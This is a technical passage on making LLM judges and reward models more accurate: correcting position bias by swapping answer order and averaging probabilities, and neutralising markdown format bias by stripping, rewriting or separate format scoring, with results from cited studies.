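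A judge might slightly prefer A for its content ($d = 0.3$) and have a strong bias towards the first slot ($\beta = 1$). When A comes first, the log-odds of picking A are 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, so the judge picks A with probability 0.79. When A comes second, the log-odds are 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, and the probability is 0.33.

| Way of combining | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | A preferred with probability 0.56 |
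| Average the log-odds | A preferred with probability 0.57 |
| Tie rule, if the judge always gives its more probable verdict | Always a tie |
| Tie rule, if the judge draws its verdicts at random with these probabilities | A wins 26% of the time, B wins 14%, tie 60% |

Averaging the log-odds gives (1.3 − 0.7)/2 = 0.3, which is the judge's preference for A's content. Averaging the probabilities gives a figure slightly closer to one half, but in this model the winner is always the same. If the judge always gives its more probable verdict, the tie rule loses the preference altogether, because the judge picks the same answer in both orders only when the quality gap is larger than the position offset. Every pair with a gap below 1 therefore becomes a tie.

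In the last row of the table, if each tie counts as half a win, A's expected score is 0.26 + 0.30 = 0.56, the same as the averaged probability. This rule therefore gives the right average over many pairs when verdicts vary at random, although its result for any one pair provides little information.

Averaging log-odds can let one overconfident verdict decide the result. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.999 in one order and 0.10 in the other, the mean probability is 0.55, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives a probability of 0.91. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 also has no finite log-odds. Averaging probabilities is safer unless the tester has good reason to trust the extreme values.

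### When the offset differs between the orders

All of this assumes that the pull towards the first slot is equally strong whichever answer is there. Suppose instead that the offset is $\beta_A$ when A comes first and $\beta_B$ when B comes first. The average of the log-odds is then

$$\frac{(d + \beta_A) + (d - \beta_B)}{2} = d + \frac{\beta_A - \beta_B}{2}.$$

If $\beta_A$ is 1 and $\beta_B$ is 1.8, the average is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and B wins although the judge prefers A's content. Averaging the probabilities also picks B. The tester can't detect this from one pair, because two measurements can't determine three unknowns.

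Some answers gain more than others from coming first. Over many pairs, these differences cancel out if they are unrelated to which model wrote the answer. But if one model's answers regularly gain more, perhaps because they have stronger openings, swap-and-average would still favour that model.

### Trials of the tie rule

Soumik tested the tie rule on two benchmarks, MT-Bench and LLMBar. The MT-Bench test measured agreement with human labels on 400 pairs. LLMBar is a set of about 200 pairs, each with one clearly better answer and one that has some superficial appeal.

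| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, tie rule | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Agreement on MT-Bench rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points. Only the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the study's 20 comparisons. Accuracy on LLMBar fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points, and the losses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama remained significant after the correction.

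The difference comes from how the two benchmarks treat ties. On MT-Bench, 24% of the human labels are ties, while four of the five judges called a tie on only 3% or 4% of pairs when grading in a single order. These judges could gain a lot by calling more ties, but only on pairs that people had also labeled ties. For Flash, the tie rule corrected 31 wrong verdicts and made 12 correct ones wrong, so people had often labeled a tie on the pairs where Flash's verdict changed with the order. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rule corrected 19 verdicts and made 16 wrong, a net gain of only three.

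On LLMBar, a tie always counts as an error. Under the tie rule, a pair counts as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, which includes the first. The rule could therefore only lower the score, apart from random variation between runs. The size of the drop shows how many pairs the judge got right in the first order but not after the swap.

The result therefore reflects the tie rule and is not a reason to avoid averaging. Suppose GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of LLMBar pairs in each order and never called a tie itself. It was right in both orders on 62.3% of pairs, so it would have been right in exactly one order on 22.2% and wrong in both on 15.5%. If each pair with contradictory verdicts earned half credit, its score would stay at 73.4%. On the pairs where both orders agreed, it would be right 80% of the time.

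Soumik counts ties as errors because users of LLM judges need a definite verdict. For users who do need one, averaging probabilities or scores is the better choice because it nearly always produces a winner. The tie rule suits testers who can use the undecided pairs, for example by sending them to a person.

### Why Claude called fewer ties with a longer prompt

Soumik also combined the tie rule with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. Claude's ties on MT-Bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, and its agreement with people rose to 69.5%. According to Soumik, the stronger prompt makes verdicts more consistent between orders, so fewer pairs trigger the tie rule.

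The longer prompt seems instead to have made Claude more willing to name a winner. With the simple prompt, Claude called 98 ties in a single order, and the tie rule added 33 more, for a total of 131. With reasoning alone, Claude called only 14 ties in a single order. If the longer prompt also produced about 14, the tie rule added about 36 to reach the final 50, so the two orders contradicted each other roughly as often as with the simple prompt. The criteria probably contributed little, because Claude called 97 ties when it had the criteria without the reasoning.

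Soumik reports smaller reductions in ties for the two Gemini models, but the published tie counts rise from 54 to 62 for Pro and from 51 to 65 for Flash. Llama's count also rises, and GPT-4o's stays at 83. These counts give no general sign that reasoning makes the tie rule less wasteful.

The number of ties is also a poor guide to whether a judge calls them on the right pairs. With the simple prompt and one order, Claude called a tie almost exactly as often as people did but had the lowest agreement of the five judges.

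### Averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner

A language model computes a probability for each possible verdict before it writes one. Recording only the written verdict discards these probabilities, which are most useful when the two orders give different verdicts.

Suppose a judge gives answer A a 0.90 probability of being better when A comes first and 0.40 when A comes second. The judge picks A in the first order and B in the second, so counting verdicts gives a tie. If the probabilities are averaged instead, A wins with 0.65 because the judge was much more confident when it picked A than when it picked B.

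Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared these two approaches in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Four judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, and each time reasoned briefly before naming the better one. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, with half credit for a tie.

| Judge | Combining the written verdicts | Averaging the probabilities first |
|---|---|---|
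| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.3% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 59.6% | 69.7% |

The three small judges gained 5 to 10 points without extra calls, since both methods need two. When the prompt also allowed ties, Llama's written verdicts were right 56.7% of the time, and averaging first raised this to 73.1%. Two contradictory verdicts already earn half credit, so averaging can add at most the other half on each such pair. If nearly all of the 16.4-point gain came from contradictions, Llama must have contradicted itself on at least about a third of the pairs.

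GPT-4o gained almost nothing. It contradicts itself less often, and once it has written out its reasoning, its probabilities contain little extra information because the probability of its chosen verdict is usually close to 1. Without reasoning, its probabilities were more spread out, and averaging them first gave 90.5%, compared with 89.7% for the written verdicts. A tester who wants graded probabilities from a judge that reasons may have to sample the reasoning several times, which costs more.

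The averaged probability is also more useful when it is kept as a number instead of being converted to a verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the squared difference between each judge's output and the correct label. For Llama with the tie option, picking a winner from the averaged distributions gave an error of 0.265 on RewardBench, worse than the 0.240 from combining written verdicts. Picking a winner is right more often than calling a tie, but a wrong winner adds more error than a tie does. Keeping the average preference as a number reduced the error to 0.222.

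Small judges may do even better if they score each answer separately instead of comparing pairs. Llama reached 79.3% when it scored answers this way without reasoning and the researchers took the mean of its probability distribution over the scores. GPT-4o did better with pairs, at 90.5% compared with 88.0% for separate scoring. Wang, Zhang and Choi therefore recommend pairwise grading for large judges and separate scoring for small ones.

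This method requires access to the judge's probabilities. Open models provide them, but commercial services may return them for only the most probable words or not at all. Averaging numerical scores is a reasonable substitute. If a judge gives A and B scores of 8 and 6 in one order and 6 and 7 in the other, the averages are 7 and 6.5, so A wins, whereas the tie rule would record a tie.

### Two calls per pair, or one in random order

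Grading two answers in both orders doubles the number of calls, but this is often affordable. Soumik estimates that, with both orders and the longer prompt, each evaluation cost about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. The choice of judge therefore affected the cost far more than the second call did, even though the two judges agreed with people at nearly the same rate, 71.0% for Gemini and 69.5% for Claude.

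The number of judge calls grows quickly with the number of answers to a prompt. Comparing every pair among $n$ answers in both orders takes $n(n-1)$ calls, which is 56 for eight answers and 240 for sixteen. If the judge instead ranks the whole list at once, covering every possible order takes $n!$ calls, or 5,040 for seven answers.

To estimate an average over many pairs, such as one model's win rate against another, a tester can halve the number of calls by grading each pair once, in a random order. Each model is equally likely to come first, so the expected result is the same as with both orders. Position bias then adds noise to the win rate but doesn't favour either model, provided that the bias is equally strong whichever model comes first.

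The added noise is small. Take a judge that never wavers, prefers A in both orders on 50% of pairs, prefers B in both orders on 30%, and picks the first answer on the remaining 20%. A's win rate is 60% by either method, with these margins of error:

| Method | Pairs | Calls | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders, half credit for contradictions | 1,000 | 2,000 | ±2.7 points |
| One random order | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±3.0 points |
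| One random order | 2,000 | 2,000 | ±2.1 points |

If more questions are available, it is better in this case to use the second call on a new pair than on the same pair in reverse order, unless most pairs are so close in quality that answer order determines the verdict.

Grading each pair in a single random order still lets you measure the first-shown rate, which is 60% for this judge, but not the flip rate. It is also a poor way to decide any individual pair. In the example with $d = 0.3$ and $\beta = 1$, a judge that always gives its more probable verdict picks whichever answer comes first, so with a random order it picks A only half the time. Averaging the probabilities from both orders picks A every time.

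### Evidence from essay scoring and ranked lists

An experiment on school and language-test essays suggests that random order works well. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) had a language model compare pairs of essays, then trained a small network to give each essay a score that fits the comparisons. They graded 5,000 randomly sampled pairs in both orders and applied the tie rule. They also tried the method without the correction for order.

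The table compares the two versions by quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with human marks that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. ASAP contains school essays, and TOEFL11 contains essays by people learning English.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed with order, ASAP / TOEFL11 | Gain from correction, ASAP | Gain from correction, TOEFL11 |
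|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% / 51.4% | +0.006 | +0.026 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 28.8% / 39.0% | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 21.6% / 23.8% | +0.009 | +0.005 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.8% / 10.5% | −0.003 | −0.006 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% / 17.0% | +0.004 | −0.003 |

Shibata and Miyamura conclude that the correction helps more when the judge is less consistent. That holds on TOEFL11, but the gains are small. Mistral changed its verdict on half of the pairs, and correcting for this raised kappa only from 0.510 to 0.536.

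The likely reason is that the uncorrected version already used random order. The researchers drew their pairs from all possible ordered pairs, so each essay should have come first about as often as second, and position errors largely cancelled out across its comparisons. The corrected version also used twice as many calls. Accuracy generally rose with the number of comparisons, so using the extra calls to compare new pairs might have helped as much.

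Ranking all the answers at once, in a random order, can also save many calls. MT-Bench has six answers per question, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 30 calls. Wang, Zhang and Choi instead shuffled the six answers and had GPT-4o rank them in one call. The pairwise preferences implied by its rankings were right 86.8% of the time, compared with 87.3% for its best result from comparing pairs in both orders. GPT-4o tended to rank earlier answers higher, but the correlation between place in the list and rank was only 0.06. On another dataset, with seven answers per question, it was 0.12. GPT-4o was the only model in this test, and a weaker judge might handle a long list much worse.

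### What ties do to a training signal

A benchmark can report ties as a separate number, but a training method has to turn them into a label or leave them out. Either choice affects what a reward model learns.

Shibata and Miyamura give a win for A the label 1, a win for B the label 0 and a tie the label 0.5. Their network predicts the probability that A wins with the Bradley-Terry formula. For a label $c$ and a predicted probability $\hat c$, the loss is

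$$-\big[c \log \hat c + (1-c)\log(1-\hat c)\big].$$

The loss is lowest when $\hat c = c$, so training with a label of 0.5 moves the two scores closer together. This treats contradictory verdicts from the two orders as evidence that the answers are equally good. Leaving the pair out avoids that assumption, but makes the remaining pairs a biased sample.

Suppose many pairs have the gap $d = 0.3$ from the example, with $\beta = 1$, and the judge draws its verdicts at random. Under the tie rule, A wins 26% of these pairs, B wins 14% and 60% are ties. The table shows the score gap a reward model would learn from each kind of label.

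| Treatment of the two orders | Average label | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tie rule, ties labelled 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Tie rule, ties left out | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Averaged log-odds, converted to a probability | 0.57 | 0.30 |

Leaving out the ties exactly doubles the gap, whatever the offset is. With $p$ as the probability that A wins when first and $q$ as the probability when second, the odds among the remaining pairs are

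$$\frac{p\,q}{(1-p)(1-q)} = e^{d+\beta} \cdot e^{d-\beta} = e^{2d}.$$

Discarding ties leaves fewer pairs and teaches the reward model an exaggerated preference. Labelling ties 0.5 keeps all the pairs but understates the preference, increasingly so as the offset grows. If the judge always gives its more probable verdict, all of these pairs become ties. Labelling them 0.5 then teaches the reward model a gap of zero, and discarding them leaves it no pairs to learn from.

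These losses occur mainly on close pairs, such as those in Feng and colleagues' harder set, where one model wrote all the answers. A developer who trains on such pairs has good reason to keep the averaged probability as a soft label and use the tie rule only when uncertain pairs would do more harm than good.

### Rearranging the text or changing the model

Some methods try to remove the disagreement between orders instead of averaging over it. *Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced PORTIA, which cuts each answer into three segments and interleaves them. The judge reads the first segment of A, the first segment of B, the second segment of A and so on, so neither answer comes entirely before the other.

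PORTIA first splits both answers at sentence boundaries into parts of about equal length and has the judge compare them in both orders. If the two verdicts agree, it returns that verdict. If not, it searches for the splits that give corresponding parts the most words in common, then has the judge compare the answers again in both orders. This takes two to four calls per pair, so it saves no calls compared with an ordinary swap.

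Li and colleagues tested six judges from 2023 on MT-Bench. When the judge had to say which answer was better, GPT-4's consistency rose from 93.4% to 97.0%, GPT-3.5's from 78.1% to 88.6% and Claude 2's from 28.3% to 83.3%. Some of this improvement may come from the second attempt, since a judge that chose at random would be consistent 50% of the time with one attempt and 75% with two. Asking the judges twice about the unaltered answers would show how much the interleaving contributes.

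In a small study with five human raters and 80 questions, agreement with the raters' majority rose from 60% to 65% for GPT-4, a difference of four questions, and from 55% to 63.75% for GPT-3.5. Claude 2's agreement rose from 6.25% to 47.5%, but the first figure is so far below chance that it suggests inconsistent verdicts were counted as disagreements. If so, greater consistency alone would raise the score.

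Li and colleagues also list "failure rates" by type of question, with coding the highest at 17%. The eight rates add up to 100%, so they appear to be each type's share of all failures. Coding still seems to cause more trouble than most other subjects, probably because a program is hard to follow in pieces. Interleaving also breaks up an answer's layout, so PORTIA is a poor choice when the judge should assess presentation too.

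PINE, introduced in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), changes how the judge processes the text. In an ordinary language model, each word can draw on earlier words but not on later ones, so the model processes the second answer in light of the first but not the reverse. The model also encodes how far apart words are, and the two answers are at different distances from the final verdict.

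PINE removes both differences. It lets the model use each answer when processing the other, while keeping the normal word order within each. It then replaces the answers' original positions with new ones, placing the answer that the model attends to more strongly closer to the text it is processing. When every layer works this way, the output is provably the same in both orders, so one call is enough.

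Ziqi Wang and colleagues report that PINE improved results on RewardBench's reasoning questions by 8 to 10 percentage points. With PINE, Llama 3 70B did better on those questions than GPT-4o. But PINE requires access to the model's internal computations, so it can't be used with a judge that is available only through a commercial service. It also adds some computation, though much less than trying every order of a long list. For two answers, grading in both orders is simpler and requires only one more call. PINE is more attractive when a judge has to compare many answers at once.

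Telling the judge to ignore the order is the easiest defence, but it is unreliable. Wang, Zhang and Choi told the judge in their pairwise prompts to avoid position bias and not to let the order influence its decision, yet Llama still often contradicted itself. They didn't test the same prompts without this instruction, so it may have helped a little. In Xu and colleagues' tests with lists of score options, a similar instruction had almost no effect. Testers who add such an instruction still need to randomise or swap the order.

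### Swapping leaves format bias in place

None of these methods corrects a preference for markdown, because each answer keeps its formatting when the order changes. In Soumik's matched pairs, the judges' format bias scores were originally as high as 0.76, and the tie rule changed them by at most 0.06.

In the model with a quality gap and a position offset, $d$ includes any format preference. Suppose a plain answer is better than a markdown answer by 0.3, but the judge's preference for markdown adds 1.5 to the markdown answer's score. The judge then favours the markdown answer by 1.2. With an offset of 1, the log-odds in its favour are 2.2 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second. The worse answer therefore wins in both orders and counts as a clear win under the tie rule.

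The tie rule can increase the influence of formatting on the remaining verdicts. When two answers are similar in quality and have the same formatting, the pair tends to become a tie, but if their formatting differs, a judge with a strong format preference picks the same winner in both orders. A developer who keeps only consistent verdicts for training may therefore keep a larger share of pairs decided by formatting.

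## Giving all answers the same format before grading

Format normalisation uses a script or a language model to give all answers the same markup before the grader reads them. Testers can instead leave the answers unchanged and tell the judge to ignore their formatting, which takes less work.

### Three methods and their costs

A rule-based script can find the markup in each answer and delete it or replace it with plain text before grading. *MDEval* (2025), a method for scoring how well models use markdown, avoids searching for patterns such as paired asterisks because markdown has several dialects and the searches make mistakes. Instead, it converts the text to HTML and reads the tags. This approach also suits stripping, since a proper markdown parser does not treat an asterisk inside a code block as emphasis.

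To rewrite the answers, the tester describes one target style in a prompt, has a language model apply it to each answer separately, and grades the results. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) contains prompts that could serve as a starting point, with instructions to change only the style and leave factual errors uncorrected. One prompt also includes an instruction to make the answer as short as possible, which would be a mistake here because it changes length and detail along with the markup.

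Telling the judge to ignore formatting takes a few extra sentences in its prompt. This works only for LLM judges, because an ordinary reward model takes no instructions.

| Method | Extra calls | Extra delay | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip by rule | None | Negligible | Damage to tables, formulas, code and nested lists |
| Rewrite with a model | One per answer | The time it takes to write the answer out again | Lost, altered or repaired content |
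| Tell the judge to ignore formatting | None | Negligible | Possible over-correction in favour of plain answers |

Rewriting is practical on a benchmark because each rewritten answer can be reused in many comparisons. Eight answers need only eight rewrites, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 calls. In online training, every answer is new, so another model would have to generate hundreds of words before the reward model could score each one. If the reward model scores an answer in one pass, the rewriting could easily take longer than the scoring.

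The common format can also be Markdown or a fixed template instead of plain text. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes converting answers from a Polish professional exam to Markdown before GPT-4o graded them. This prevents parsing errors but doesn't equalise the formatting, because each answer keeps its own headings and lists. *SGHA* (2026), which tests a system for finding research problems, sorts every output into the same named fields before LLM judges see it. If a system didn't produce a field, the entry stays "not provided" instead of being filled with invented content. Such a template suits long proposals better than short chat answers.

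### One answer before and after stripping

Suppose a user asks how a script should retry a failed connection. A correct answer might look like this in markdown:

```text
**Double the wait** after each failure. After failure $n$, wait $t = 2^{n-1}$ seconds.

| Failure (n) | Wait (s) | Total wait (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |

1. Try to connect.
2. If that fails:
   - wait t seconds
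   - go back to step 1
3. Send the data.

~~~python
n = 0
while not connect():
    n += 1
    time.sleep(2 ** (n - 1))
send(data)
~~~
```

A crude script deletes the symbols and list markers and joins the lines of each block:

```text
Double the wait after each failure. After failure n, wait t = 2n-1 seconds.

Failure (n) Wait (s) Total wait (s) 1 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 7

Try to connect. If that fails: wait t seconds go back to step 1 Send the data.

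n = 0 while not connect(): n += 1 time.sleep(2 (n - 1)) send(data)
```

| Element | What happened to it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Bold opening | Lost its asterisks | Cosmetic |
| Table | Became a row of nine numbers | A patient reader can reconstruct it |
| Nested steps | Lost their numbers and levels | "Step 1" refers to nothing, and sending the data looks like part of the response to a failure |
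| Code | Lost its line breaks, indentation and power operator | It no longer runs |
| Formula | $2^{n-1}$ became 2n-1 | It gives waits of 1, 3 and 5 seconds instead of 1, 2 and 4 |

The damaged formula now contradicts the table below it, so a careful judge has good reason to mark a correct answer wrong, while a judge that missed the contradiction would score it more accurately.

*ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark for software that converts documents to text, lists many of the same faults, including dropped list markers, list items run together on one line, and code blocks that read like paragraphs. It also lists struck-out text that the software omits. A formatting stripper makes a worse error if it keeps the struck-out text and deletes only the marks, because `Take ~~two tablets~~ one tablet` then becomes "Take two tablets one tablet".

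A more careful script would copy code exactly, write the formula as 2^(n-1), repeat the column names in each row of the table, and label the steps 1, 2, 2a, 2b and 3. This would preserve the answer's meaning, but also much of its structure. Short parallel lines after a colon still read like a list without bullets, and a judge that favours lists may be responding to those lines rather than to the bullets. Joining the lines into a paragraph hides the list better but makes the steps harder to follow. A tester can measure the remaining bias by stripping both versions in a set of matched pairs and grading them again. If the two stripped texts differ and the judge still prefers the one that used to be a list, the script hasn't removed enough of the list structure.

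### Asking the judge to reason step by step

Soumik recommends normalising the format or telling the judge to disregard it, but tested neither. The closest test in that paper used a prompt that made the judge analyse the answers step by step before giving a verdict. On the matched pairs, this lowered the markdown bias score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. The corresponding win rates fell from 88% to 80% and from 84% to about 75%. Most of the preference for markdown therefore remained, and the size of the reduction is uncertain because the test used only 50 questions.

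The reduction also disappeared when Soumik combined the reasoning with five scoring criteria and the tie rule. Claude's bias score was then 0.73, slightly above its starting score, and Gemini's was 0.74. One of the five criteria was clarity, which may have led the judges to give credit for layout. Soumik didn't test the criteria one by one, so this is a guess.

With reasoning, Claude's agreement with human labels rose from 58.0% to 65.2% on MT-Bench and from 74.0% to 87.0% on LLMBar. Claude also called far fewer ties on MT-Bench, which could explain much of the gain there. Gemini's format bias fell by nearly as much as Claude's, but its agreement rose only from 66.0% to 66.2% on MT-Bench and didn't change on LLMBar. Soumik measured bias and agreement on different answers, so we can't tell from these figures whether the judges made better decisions because markdown influenced them less.

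### Telling the judge to ignore formatting

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction. They took 500 school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. They used Llama 3.3-70B to add headings, LaTeX equations and a boxed result to each incorrect solution, and to rewrite each correct one as plain text. The judge had to pick the correct solution. In the instruction, they explained what formatting bias is and told the judge to "Judge the MATH, not the presentation".

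They also tried a self-critique, in which the judge gives a verdict, analyses whether formatting influenced it, and then decides again. This takes two extra calls. The table shows their accuracy figures converted into errors.

| Judge | Errors with the standard prompt | Errors with the warning | Errors after self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24 | 27 | 14 |
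| Gemma 4 26B | 44 | 46 | 22 |

When warned about formatting, all three judges made slightly more errors, although Yin and colleagues say that warnings bring consistent improvements. The increases are small enough to be chance. The standard prompt already told the judges to focus on correctness and avoid bias, so the warning may have added little. A similar warning about invented citations raised Gemma's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8%, so the failure on formatting isn't a general inability to follow such instructions.

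Self-critique reduced the errors by a third for Claude and by about half for Gemma. Some of the reduction may come from the models checking the mathematics a second time. Yin and colleagues partly tested this by asking Claude to look for "any systematic bias" without naming one. Claude then made 13 errors, about the same as with the standard prompt. This suggests that naming the bias matters, but the evidence is weak because there were so few errors.

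The design has two larger gaps. The judges never graded the same solutions without the formatting, so nobody knows how many of the 12, 24 and 44 errors were ordinary math mistakes. The plain solution was also always correct, so a judge that over-corrected and always picked the plainer answer would score 100%. To detect over-correction, the test would need an equal number of pairs in which the formatted solution is correct.

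### Rewriting every answer in one style

The most careful trial of rewriting used consumer complaints instead of model answers. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) took 500 complaints about financial companies, each in 36 versions written in the style of people of different ages, places, education and social status. GPT-4o mini rewrote every version in one plain, polite style and then decided what remedy the customer should get. Before the rewriting, it was slightly more generous to complaints in a college-educated or high-status style. Rewriting cut the education gap by 94% and the status gap by 87%.

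A second decision system, Jev, also slightly favoured older and college-educated styles, but after the same rewriting it favoured the younger and less educated ones by almost as much. Rewriting that removes the differences for one grader can therefore create new ones for another. The method worked for GPT-4o mini, which had also done the rewriting, but the study doesn't establish whether that mattered.

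Rewriting didn't make individual decisions detectably more stable for either system. Priest suggests that this is because a rewrite is just another wording of the same complaint, and the decision still depends on the wording. If the same is true of graders, rewriting could reduce their average preference for markdown but leave single verdicts about as noisy as before.

Priest also measured how many tokens the rewriting used and how often it changed facts. A rewrite used about 390 input tokens and 220 output tokens, roughly as many as the decision itself. Two other language models checked 150 of the rewritten texts against their sources. At least one of them flagged a changed fact that could affect the remedy in 6.5% of texts, and both did in 0.2%. If rewriting changed graded answers at the higher rate, 1 − 0.935² = 12.6% of pairs would contain at least one altered answer. At the lower rate,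 0.4% would. Priest warns that the true rate of changes per text may lie outside the range of 0.2% to 6.5%. Long technical answers also contain more facts that a rewrite could change than a complaint does. GPT-4o's plain versions of the RM-Bench answers had also lost some content.

A rewriter can also repair an answer by quietly correcting an error. Suppose a share $a$ of a model's answers is correct, and rewriting damages a share $d$ of the correct answers and repairs a share $r$ of the wrong ones. The share that is correct after rewriting is

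$$a(1-d) + (1-a)r = r + (1-d-r)\,a.$$

A difference between two models is therefore multiplied by $1 - d - r$. If rewriting damages 5% of correct answers and repairs 10% of wrong ones, a lead of 20 points becomes 17. This assumes that rewriting affects both models' answers equally, which is unlikely if only one model uses tables and formulas. If both models are right 80% of the time and rewriting damages 5% of the correct answers from only the model that uses them, that model drops to 76%, and the tester has replaced a bonus for formatting with a penalty. The same arithmetic applies to a stripping script, which can damage answers but is unlikely to repair them.

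The rewriter's own style is another source of bias, because LLM judges tend to favour text that they wrote. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this self-preference as how much more often a judge chose its own answers than a panel of other models chose them. After DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in each pair in an "attractive" style, the difference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 points for Llama 3.1-70B. This is only indirect evidence about markdown, because the target style wasn't plain text and the reference was a panel of models instead of experts.

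Chen and colleagues excluded DeepSeek from the panel in this test because it had written the new versions. A tester should likewise choose a rewriter from a different family than the judge and the models under test. Otherwise the rewriter may leave one model's answers almost unchanged and edit the other models' answers more heavily.

### How much accuracy matching can add

RM-Bench gives a rough estimate of how much perfect normalisation would improve accuracy. If style is independent of correctness, a reward model's overall accuracy is the average of its easy, normal and hard scores. Giving both answers the same style leaves only the normal comparisons, so accuracy would rise from 70.1% to 74.7% for Skywork-Reward, from 67.0% to 71.3% for FsfairX, and from 52.2% to 54.2% for the Tulu model. Removing markdown without matching length would probably improve accuracy less.

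The gain is modest because matching formats also removes an accidental advantage the judge had when the right answer was the more elaborate one. Skywork-Reward gains 28 points on pairs where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style but loses 14 points on pairs where the right answer had it. If the right answer is the more elaborate one more than about twice as often as the wrong one, matching lowers overall accuracy. This could well happen on a leaderboard where strong models also format more. A drop in agreement with experts would not then prove that matching had damaged any answers, because the biased judge had been choosing some right answers for their formatting.

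### Scoring format as a separate criterion

Normalisation also removes formatting that the user asked for. If someone requests a table and one model supplies it while another writes a paragraph, the two answers can look almost the same once the formatting is stripped, so the grader can't give credit for following the request.

This becomes a bigger problem in training. Under the formula for the best policy in the section on training experiments, adding $b$ to the reward for a feature multiplies the odds of that feature by $e^{b/\eta}$. If stripping removes a feature without trace, $b$ is zero and the reward doesn't favor using it more or less than before. The reward also doesn't favor using it well, since a broken table or an unclosed code block doesn't lower the score. If stripping makes tables hard to read, $b$ is negative. With $b = -0.2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a policy that started with tables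 in 20% of its answers would end with tables in about 3%.

A developer can avoid both problems by grading content and format separately:

1. Grade the content on the normalised text.
2. Grade the format on the original answer, using only what the user asked for or what the task clearly needs.
3. Combine the two with a fixed rule, such as $C + wF$, where $C$ is the content score and $F$ is a format score from 0 to 1.

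The weight $w$ limits how much formatting can affect the score. With $w = 0.3$, a well-formatted answer can outscore another only if its content scores less than 0.3 lower. Soumik's scoring criteria set no such limit, because the judges read the formatted text, scored each criterion and then gave a separate verdict that didn't have to follow from the scores. The combined prompt's poor result is therefore not evidence against this design.

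Several projects already grade format alone. *ReFormBench* (2026) gives its graders a definition of each feature, whether the user requires or forbids it, and the exact conditions for passing. These instructions are much easier to apply consistently than a general question about presentation. To decide whether a format criterion should apply, a developer could adapt a prompt that Bharadwaj and colleagues used to label whether a question explicitly or implicitly asks for a list.

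LLM format graders make errors too. In *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026), Gemma 3 27B was told to check whether translations preserved the formatting of the original and to ignore their meaning. The researchers checked by hand and found that some individual verdicts were wrong, although the total number of faulty translations was reliable enough for their purposes. Errors can cancel out in a total but not in the reward for a single answer, so it is better to use a script to check simple requirements such as a table with three columns.

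MDEval has a leading model reformat an answer, then scores the original's structure by comparing its HTML tags with those of the reformatted version. This separates structure from wording, but using the score as a reward would teach a policy to copy the leading model's formatting habits, including any excessive formatting.

MedVision, a medical-imaging benchmark, normally counts an answer only if it appears between the required tags. It also reports a second set of scores using *LLM-judge output parsing*, in which a language model looks for the answer anywhere in the response. Comparing the two scores shows how much of a model's apparent failure came from not following the output format.

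These projects support the claim that graders can score format separately. The case for combining the scores still rests mostly on reasoning about how grading should be designed, since none of the projects tested whether a normalised content score plus a format score agrees better with experts than one score for the whole answer.

### A check against expert labels

A developer can test normalisation before relying on it. The check needs a few hundred pairs of real answers on which experts have decided whose content is better:

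1. Have the experts judge content and format separately, and show them the answers with the formatting displayed as a user would see it.
2. Sort the pairs by whether the better answer has more markup, the worse answer has more, or they have about the same amount.
3. Grade every pair as written and after normalisation, in both orders, with the same judge and prompt.
4. Grade the unaltered pairs once more to get a repeat baseline.
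5. Compare each set of verdicts with the experts' verdicts on content.

Here is an invented result for 300 pairs, with 100 in each group.

| Which answer has more markup | Correct as written | Correct after normalisation | Corrected / newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer | 92 | 85 | 2 / 9 |
| About the same | 80 | 79 | 4 / 5 |
| Worse answer | 58 | 72 | 18 / 4 |
| All pairs | 230 | 236 | 24 / 18 |

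Overall accuracy rises by only two points, with a margin of error of about four, which wouldn't justify the extra work on its own. But the gap between the first and third groups falls from 34 points to 13. That 21-point reduction has a margin of error of about 11, so it is good evidence that the judge depends less on formatting than before.

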